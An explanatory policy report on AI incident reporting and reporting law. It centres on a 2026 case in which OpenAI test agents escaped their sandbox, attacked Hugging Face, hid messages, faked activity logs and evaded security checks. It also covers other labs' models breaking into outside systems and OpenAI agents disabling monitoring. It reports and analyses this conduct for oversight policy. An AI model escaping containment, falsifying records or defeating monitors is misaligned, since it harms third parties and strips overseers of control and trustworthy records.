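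To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second count that does not depend on people choosing to report. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the reactions people had reported per 10,000 daily doses sold of two eye medicines with those found per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for them. An AI developer could similarly have pharmacists check a random sample of conversations about medicines. That would show how often the model gives a wrong dose, but the developer would still have to contact users to find out how many followed the advice.

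### Why counts need usage figures

Even a complete count of harmful events does not show how risky a model is to use without a count of its users. Suppose there are 30 reports of dosage errors for Model A and 60 for the other models combined. If Model A has 10 million users and the others have 20 million, both groups have three reports per million users. Model A's reporting ratio of 3 then comes entirely from its users filing fewer reports about everything else. But if Model A has only 2 million users, it has 15 reports per million, five times as many as the others.

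To estimate risk, analysts need to know how widely people use a model and how often they make the kind of request that can go wrong. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of this information first among the unresolved problems for AI reporting. Developers have these figures, but the 2025 transparency index found that they publish few of them.

Driverless cars are an exception. Gailmard and colleagues write that NHTSA introduced a rule requiring developers of automated driving systems to submit crash data within a day of a crash. Because the reports are mandatory, they depend less on publicity than voluntary ones do, and analysts can divide the number of crashes by miles driven. If a company's cars have 100 crashes in 10 million miles one year and 200 in 40 million the next, the number of crashes has doubled, but the rate has fallen from ten per million miles to five.

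At a NIST workshop in May 2026, Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, used driverless cars to explain the difference between harm and exposure (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Exposure is the amount of contact people have with a technology. Driverless cars are becoming more common, so exposure to them is rising, but they are also getting safer per mile.

A rate per mile still needs careful interpretation, since a mile on an empty highway is easier than a mile past a school. For chatbots, it isn't obvious what to count instead of miles. Conversations are easy to count, but few involve medical advice. For dosage errors, the number of questions about doses would be much more informative, but developers would have to classify conversations by topic to get it.

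### Aviation's success and the railroads' failure

Wei and Heim treat the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. Pilots and other aviation workers can use it to describe mistakes and hazards, including near misses. NASA, which runs the system for the FAA, removes identifying details from the reports. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. The industry also took part early in the system's design.

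ASRS has received more than 2 million reports since 1975 and has revealed safety information that was not available elsewhere. This is good evidence that people trust the system and that investigators learn from it. It is much harder to measure how many accidents the system has prevented, because many other things have made flying safer over the same period.

The Federal Railroad Administration tried to copy this success with the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), which NASA also runs. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. A trusted administrator and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough. Each company decides whether taking part is worth the effort, and companies can learn less from a system with few members.

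AI may be closer to the railroads in this respect. Wei and Heim note that AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programs also depend on labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Aviation reports come from a single industry, but a general-purpose model can cause harm in a hospital, a bank or a school, and the people who notice harm in these different settings have little contact with one another.

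### Wei and Heim's seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, medicines, dams and pesticides. They describe each reporting system by seven design choices. The choices behind ASRS are nearly the opposite of those behind the FDA's mandatory reporting system for device manufacturers.

| Choice | Options | ASRS | Device manufacturers' reports to the FDA |
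|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Largely accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties or governments | Aviation workers, to NASA | Companies, to their regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Mostly harm and malfunctions |
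| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Open |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing of lessons | Disclosure and possible regulatory action |

The choice of goal shapes most of the other choices. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway will probably describe the mistake more honestly if the report can't end their career. A regulator that wants to hold someone responsible needs a name and proof, but its power to punish discourages pilots from reporting. Few systems serve both learning and accountability, so Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

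A body with no power to punish, like NASA in aviation, can earn more trust from the people who send it reports. Regulators may also have a reason not to seek reports, because a long list of accidents can make them look ineffective. But a body without the power to punish cannot force a company to fix a problem, and victims may never learn from confidential reports who was responsible.

Accountability can also prevent harm directly. Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim, found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 percent when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having a breach to report. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about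 data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

### Mandatory reports, voluntary reports or both

Mandatory reporting rules can produce reports that companies would not otherwise send. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers file 90 percent of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to. But these rules usually cover only severe harm, which is rare. In one hospital study, less than 1 percent of reported incidents caused major harm, and 82 percent caused none. A system that accepted only reports of major harm would have missed almost all the incidents the hospital could learn from.

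Gailmard and colleagues recommend a hybrid system in which AI developers would have to report certain severe events, set out in a short list, and users and other businesses could report anything else voluntarily. The FDA already uses such a system for medical devices. It requires reports from manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals, and accepts voluntary reports from patients and health workers. The California report of June 2025 made much the same recommendation for AI.

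The case for adverse-event reporting starts from the limits of pre-release testing. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by Gailmard, Spence and Daniel Ho, compares AI with social media. Because social media companies did not have to monitor or report harm systematically, policymakers knew little about effects on mental health until those effects became a crisis. The researchers argue that regular reports would show legislators where existing law is enough and where it leaves a gap, without requiring a large new agency.

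Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of reporting systems and compared 11 systems. They identified five features to get right: which events people report, regular review of the rules, penalties and legal protections, the mix of mandatory and voluntary reports, and access to the data. All 11 systems give the public at least some access, although the Aviation Safety Reporting System releases only anonymized reports. The researchers make a good case that a reporting system for AI is feasible, but they do not estimate how much harm it would prevent.

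The paper recommends starting with a narrow mandatory reporting list and expanding it as the government gains experience. A long or vague list could make serious events hard to find among trivial ones. But the paper acknowledges that a short list of dramatic failures may leave out common harms such as bias.

Gailmard and colleagues also argue that event reports leave companies less discretion than periodic self-assessments, because an actual event triggers the report. This argument is only partly convincing, because the carmakers in Wei and Heim's example still had room to dispute what counted as a safety defect. A narrow list of reportable events would help only if the government also defined each item precisely.

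Another recommendation is to use existing systems where possible. The FDA would receive reports about AI in medical devices, for example, and ASRS those about AI in aviation. This would save money and use existing expertise, but some reports may not belong to any existing agency. A general chatbot that gives a father the wrong dose may not count as a medical device. Someone would need to receive such reports and pass them on. US cybersecurity lacks this kind of coordination. Wei and Heim report that 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap, making it hard to combine the data.

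In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor advises governments to collect reports of AI security incidents first, because they already have institutions for this and companies resist it less. Companies fear that records of other kinds of harm could be used against them in lawsuits. Starting with security would probably be easier politically, but it would leave out the overdose, since nobody attacked the model.

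For a few events, one report should be enough to trigger a response, because waiting for a high reporting ratio would mean waiting for a catastrophe to happen again. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list for AI, consisting of help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and loss of the developer's control over a model.

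### Harms that have no single event

Some harms build up across many people without producing an event that anyone would report. Gomez and colleagues call them "standing conditions". Their main example is psychological harm from long-term use of chatbots, which has no clear beginning or end and may not involve any single conversation that looks serious.

Researchers designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international attention, then tested them on ten incidents, most of them real and well documented. Five incidents qualified for escalation and two for a lower-level alert, while three needed no international response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for cumulative harm.

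One difficult case involved sexualized images of real people, made without their consent using xAI's chatbot Grok. At the peak, users produced about 6,700 an hour. Assessed individually, each image rated 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, too low to trigger escalation. The extent of the harm became clear only when the researchers assessed the images together. EU rules already require banks to group related computer failures in this way when they have the same cause.

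Psychological harm was harder to fit into the scheme. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, showed signs of serious mental health problems such as psychosis or mania. This case met the criteria for escalation after the researchers grouped many conversations. But it did not reach the "severe" level in any single category of harm, so the decision to escalate it seems to have depended partly on the researchers' judgment. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently.

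OpenAI's figure does not show that ChatGPT caused these problems, because in any group of several hundred million people, many would have psychosis or mania without using a chatbot. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who do not use it, or follow the same people over time. Even a large number of event reports cannot provide this comparison.

Gomez and colleagues propose a different trigger, which they call tolerance-based monitoring. Developers would agree on categories of harm, then measure each one continuously and report any unusual rise. Banks monitor fraud this way. They accept that some will always happen and act when losses pass a set level. If signs of psychosis normally appeared in 7 of every 10,000 users, for example, a regulator might require a report when the figure passed 9.

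Reporting when a rate departs from its normal level would reveal changes that event reports miss, but a steady rate would never trigger a report, even if the normal level is already harmful. A rate might also rise only because a company has improved its detection software. Developers hold nearly all the data, so they could choose both the starting level and the tolerance unless someone else sets them. A regulator could address some of these problems by setting the categories and having outsiders check the measurements.

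### What the public databases contain

Two public databases already collect AI incidents, and both depend heavily on news coverage. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, where human editors review submissions and group reports of the same event under one incident number. By mid-May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports, roughly four for each incident.

The database's incident numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July, one of its editors reports in *AI Incident Roundup*, a regular summary (Atherton, 2026). The database added 148 incidents between May and July, compared with 109 in the previous three months and 108 in the three before that. Atherton warns that these counts partly reflect what the editors chose to research, so the increase of more than a third should not be read as an equal rise in AI incidents.

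After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than 2 million people. The search preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored, but the count doesn't mean that Kosovo has an unusual number of AI incidents, because other countries may have had just as many that no editor looked for.

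New entries can also describe old events. One incident added in this period was a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, in which police had allegedly relied on facial recognition. The totals for past years therefore keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* points out, and this affects claims about trends. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, used the database to report that incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2024. More harm, wider use of AI, greater media interest and more thorough searching could all have contributed to that increase.

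The OECD's monitor is much larger because it is mostly automated. It draws on Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. AI then summarizes each event and classifies it as an incident, which has caused harm, or a hazard, which could cause harm. In early December 2026, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards, roughly 600 more than around November 10.

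The automatic labels can be odd. The monitor's entries for December 1 include a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data center in orbit, which it labeled a hazard. Another entry, labeled an incident, combined real attacks on the Canadian government with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. A separate entry also covered AI-assisted attacks on Canadian government networks, so the monitor may have counted the same attacks twice. A few entries from one day do not give an error rate, but anyone using the total should check a sample first.

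The OECD also compares incidents with all AI news, and says that incidents have recently received more coverage but make up a smaller share of the total. The share helps correct for the general growth in AI news, but it doesn't measure risk, because a month full of product launches would lower it without making anyone safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) is more careful. It sorts incidents into 14 themes and describes how media attention to each has changed, without treating attention as a count of harm.

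Journalists tend to report events that are visible, unusual or involve famous people. A fake photograph of two actors can appear in the OECD's monitor within a day, while a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches in time will probably never appear in either database. Journalists also rarely have access to the conversation, the model version or the developer's logs, which an investigator would need to find the cause. The databases are therefore much better evidence that a kind of harm has happened than of how often or why it happens.

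## What must AI companies report by law, and did the laws catch the incidents of 2026?

A legal duty to report can reveal events that no journalist hears about, but only if the law counts them as incidents. California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report some incidents since January 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company, and a state official later told legislators that the attack fell below the law's threshold. The public learned about it mainly because the companies involved chose to publish what they knew.

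### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
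- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

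New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define "critical safety incident" identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A hiring system that illegally rejects older applicants could cause a serious incident in the EU, but the three US laws would not cover it.

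| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident (same definition in New York and Illinois) | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation |
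| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Restricted access to reports on internal use | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Officials must protect confidential information | Set by each member state |
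| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The California deadlines come from the statute, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, and New York's come from the bill text published by the New York State Senate. New York's original penalties were ten times higher, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The legislature cut them to bring the law closer to California's.

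Article 73 covers AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices. Article 55 already applies, but Article 73 will have little practical effect for some time because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now start on December 2, 2027 for most sensitive uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

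Developers that sign the Code of Practice have two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must then send updates until the incident is resolved and a final report afterward.

California requires much less detail. A report to Cal OES must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later but does not have to.

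### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block such work. It ran the models in a sandbox with no direct internet access.

OpenAI had asked the models to hack, but only inside the test. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied software to the sandbox, and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers, according to OpenAI's disclosure of the incident (OpenAI, 2026).

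Besides stealing test answers, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool OpenAI used to monitor its security.

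| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| July 18 or 19 | OpenAI finds evidence of the escape |
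| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside evaluators publish theirs |

The July dates come from *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien that places the first escape attempts around July 9. The memo was written before the technical report, which showed that OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet about six weeks before July 9.

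Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI said its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that unnamed people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI could have found the activity in its own logs after others reported it. OpenAI agrees that Hugging Face had begun containing the attack before the two companies' teams were in contact.

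OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The company did not say which authorities or when.

The outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, described the agents' behavior in detail, including that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But OpenAI limited the evaluators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warning in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated the incident. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of how its staff responded.

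### Why California said the threshold was not met

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His conclusion is easy to understand for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

**Access to model weights.** The agents took code and credentials, but no account of the attack describes anyone stealing or altering a frontier model's weights. The law also requires a death or injury, and nobody was hurt.

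**Catastrophic harm.** The agents' conduct closely matches the law's description, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

**Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its agents, but loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, legislators had narrowed certain kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, to address opponents' concerns. If loss of control had been reportable by itself, OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the attack.

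**Deception of the developer** is the only kind of incident that requires no physical harm or property damage. The attack has to meet several conditions at once to qualify, and whether it does is much less clear.

One legal requirement is that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that this was uncertain, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence became much stronger on August 26, when METR and Redwood reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The agents had also evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they tried less hard to avoid human attention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Snow testified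 16 days before these findings came out.

The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the words "this behavior" better. On KQED's reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything that happened during a test.

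Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the attack caused limited financial loss and fell far short of mass casualties. But the condition concerns risk, so an attack that did little damage could still satisfy it. Agents that can break into a technology company unsupervised might also be able to break into a hospital or a power company. However, almost any improvement in a model's hacking ability increases risk in this sense, and the law does not define how much of an increase is "material".

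The state's conclusion was reasonable given what was public on August 10, but the later evidence of faked logs weakened it. A Cal OES spokesperson afterward told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. This is true, but it doesn't explain why agents that falsified records while escaping their developer's control would fall outside the deception category.

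The definition also depends on facts that a developer often can't establish without a full investigation, such as whether a model deceived it or whether catastrophic risk has increased. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports should supply such facts, so a law should not require companies to establish them before reporting an incident.

Even a report on the Hugging Face attack might have given the state very little information. Arnold and Llerena list questions that outside experts asked in July, including how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A developer could complete California's four required items without answering any of these questions. OpenAI answered the last one in its technical report, which no California incident-reporting law required it to publish.

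### Would New York or the EU have covered it?

New York's law was not yet in force. Whether EU law covered the incidents depends on how officials interpret several untested provisions, so any conclusion drawn from the wording is analysis, not an official ruling.

The RAISE Act would probably have led to the same result as SB 53, because it uses the same definition. New York's legislature first passed a broader definition that covered a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and critical failures of technical controls, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. That version would have fit the Hugging Face attack much better, though a developer could still have disputed that the risk had increased. An amending bill repealed the earlier text before it took effect.

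The EU Code of Practice has the most suitable category, serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting deadline. Agents running code on 41 of another company's servers would very likely qualify. But The Next Web notes that the reporting duty in Article 55 of the AI Act applies only after a developer has placed a model on the market. OpenAI says that an internal research model it never intended to release did most of the hacking. Article 2 also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

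OpenAI's position is weaker for the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released publicly in stages in June and July. If Sol was already available in Europe when it took part in the attack, the exemption for testing before release might not apply. OpenAI could argue that the version it tested had reduced safeguards and was not available to any customer. The AI Office would have to decide whether that version counts as the same model.

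Article 73 would not have applied even without the postponement, because a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI is not a high-risk system on the EU market.

SB 53 is better than the EU Act in that it covers frontier models that a company uses only internally, but its definition of an incident excludes the attack. A law that combined California's coverage of internal models with the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches would have applied to the attack.

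Shorter deadlines would have made little difference once OpenAI understood what had happened. The table shows when a report would have been due if each rule had applied.

| Event that starts the clock | New York (72 hours) | EU Code (5 days) | California (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alert, June 27 | June 30 | July 2 | July 12 |
| Evidence of the escape, July 18 | July 21 | July 23 | August 2 |

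OpenAI's public statement of July 21 met all three deadlines in the bottom row. A report on the earlier warning signs could have been much more useful, because the attack did not start until July 11. OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet in late May. If California's 15-day limit had covered near misses, OpenAI would have had to report this by around mid-June.

A report in June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff had reviewed the June alert and decided the test could continue, and officials with less information might have agreed. Someone at Cal OES would have needed the expertise to recognize the danger and the authority to act. SB 53 requires the office to review developers' reports, but the law's reporting provisions do not let it stop a test.

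### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

In July, KQED pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed models escaping containment, and cautioned that the other developers might have had incidents they had not disclosed. Within about two months, Meta and Google had confirmed incidents of their own.

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

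Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either. Anthropic's four cases fall outside the law more clearly than the attack on Hugging Face does, because they involved no concealment and so the deception category does not apply. This is odd, since a model that openly breaks into a company can do as much damage as one that conceals the break-in.

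On July 28, OpenAI said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack, though its agents had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. Reuters later linked the company to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models while it reviewed cases of agents exceeding their instructions on US government websites, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026).

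These disclosures show that escapes during testing happened at more than one company, but not which company had the most. Anthropic found its cases by searching its old records, and a company that searched less thoroughly would probably report fewer. The counts also depend on how many tests each company runs.

Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that voluntarily disclose information will face greater scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A reporting duty for every large developer would reduce this disadvantage, but a company could still avoid finding incidents by not looking for them.

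Covino and colleagues suggest that Congress ask every frontier developer how often its internal models exceeded their authorized limits in the past year, and how many of those events it disclosed to a government, an affected company or the public. If the developers all used the same definition of these events, outsiders could begin to estimate how many of them voluntary disclosure leaves out.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

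OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident*. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for dangerous behavior, such as hacking or accessing confidential data, and to set stricter security rules throughout development.

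These changes would address the period when the attack took place. But monitoring gives the public or the state evidence only if the developer has to share what it finds. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert in June, but nobody outside the company learned of it until August.

The request could also benefit OpenAI commercially. The company said its new protections had required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, said smaller competitors might not be able to absorb such costs. The law could limit this problem by applying the most expensive duties only to companies above its existing $500 million revenue threshold.

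The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants companies to be required to publish agent traces, which record what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Traces would answer many questions that a short report leaves open. They could also reveal security flaws and private data, so companies would need time before publication to fix the flaws and remove sensitive details.

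### Subpoenas and lawsuits

State and federal officials acted without waiting for new reporting laws. In August, the attorneys general of Iowa and 14 other states asked OpenAI to preserve all relevant documents and to stop the tests that had led to the hack until it could run them safely. They also asked the company not to punish employees for protected whistleblowing, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). Alabama then issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced on August 24.

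The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

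The FTC is using its existing power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. This power lets it demand far more than Cal OES receives in an incident report, including internal emails and sworn testimony, whether or not anyone was injured. But the FTC must focus on whether companies misled or unfairly harmed consumers, so it might not pursue evidence about a model's abilities that is irrelevant to that question. It also doesn't normally release the evidence it collects unless it brings a case or publishes its findings.

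California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards while misleading the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged conduct.

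The complaint also disclosed a figure that no incident report had made public. OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, how many tests it ran, and how many cases affected anyone outside the company. Some may have been minor events that staff stopped within seconds.

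Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In response to subpoenas, the company allegedly supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If this is accurate, even subpoenas did not quickly produce the evidence the state wanted. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over documents, but this may take years.

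OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organizations. It said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support this last point, but they don't refute the allegation that OpenAI ignored its own warning signs.

One event in the complaint may fit SB 53's deception category better than the Hugging Face attack does. Boone reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. The public can't check whether OpenAI reported the event to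 Cal OES, because such reports are confidential.

### What Cal OES can tell the public

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well SB 53's reporting system is working. The law does not require Cal OES to publish anything about the reports it receives before its first annual summary, due from January 1, 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) call for California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

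The summary will go to the Legislature and the governor. It must be anonymized and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Cal OES could still publish how many incidents it reviewed, how many fell into each of the four categories, how many involved internal use, and how long developers took to report them.

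Cal OES might find even these figures hard to release. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a description of a single incident could identify the developer without naming it. If Cal OES reviewed only two or three reports, it might publish little more than the total.

A total of zero could mean that no qualifying incident occurred, or that companies failed to recognize or report one. After a year in which four major developers acknowledged break-ins during tests, zero would mostly show how narrow the definition is. A higher total might include events that no developer reported, because members of the public can also submit reports and the summary covers every incident that Cal OES has reviewed.

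The attorney general must publish a separate annual summary of reports from employees whom SB 53 protects, also starting in January 2027. If employees reported several dangers while companies reported no incidents, legislators would have good reason to investigate. Legislators may see more than the public does, because Cal OES and the attorney general can send them individual incident reports after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

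## What legal and contractual risks do independent researchers face?

Officials who rely on incident reports learn what companies choose or are obliged to tell them. Independent researchers can look for dangers themselves, but their tests may break a developer's terms of service. The usual penalty is losing an account. Lawsuits and prosecutions are much less likely, but either could take years and cost a great deal, so even a weak legal threat may stop a project.

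Suppose a university researcher wants to check whether a newly released chatbot's safeguards work. She opens an account, sends requests the chatbot should refuse, and tries different wordings. She then saves the answers and publishes a paper.

| Step | Risk | Who can act | Likely worst result | Documented or feared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account and testing | Breaking the terms of service | The developer | Suspension and lost fees | Documented |
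| Testing | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Prosecutors or the developer | A criminal charge or a civil suit | Feared |
| Testing | Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | The copyright owner or prosecutors | Damages | Feared |
| Storing outputs | Laws against possessing certain images | Prosecutors | Prison | Feared |
| Publishing | A claim for breach of contract | The developer | Damages or a court order | Feared |

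### Terms of service

Developers' terms commonly ban bypassing a model's safeguards, which may be the central step of a researcher's test. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use prohibited users from bypassing its safety mitigations. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy banned jailbreaking without the company's permission. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI banned getting around safety filters, though Google said it might make exceptions for scientific purposes. Companies revise these documents often, so researchers have to check the version in force on the day they test.

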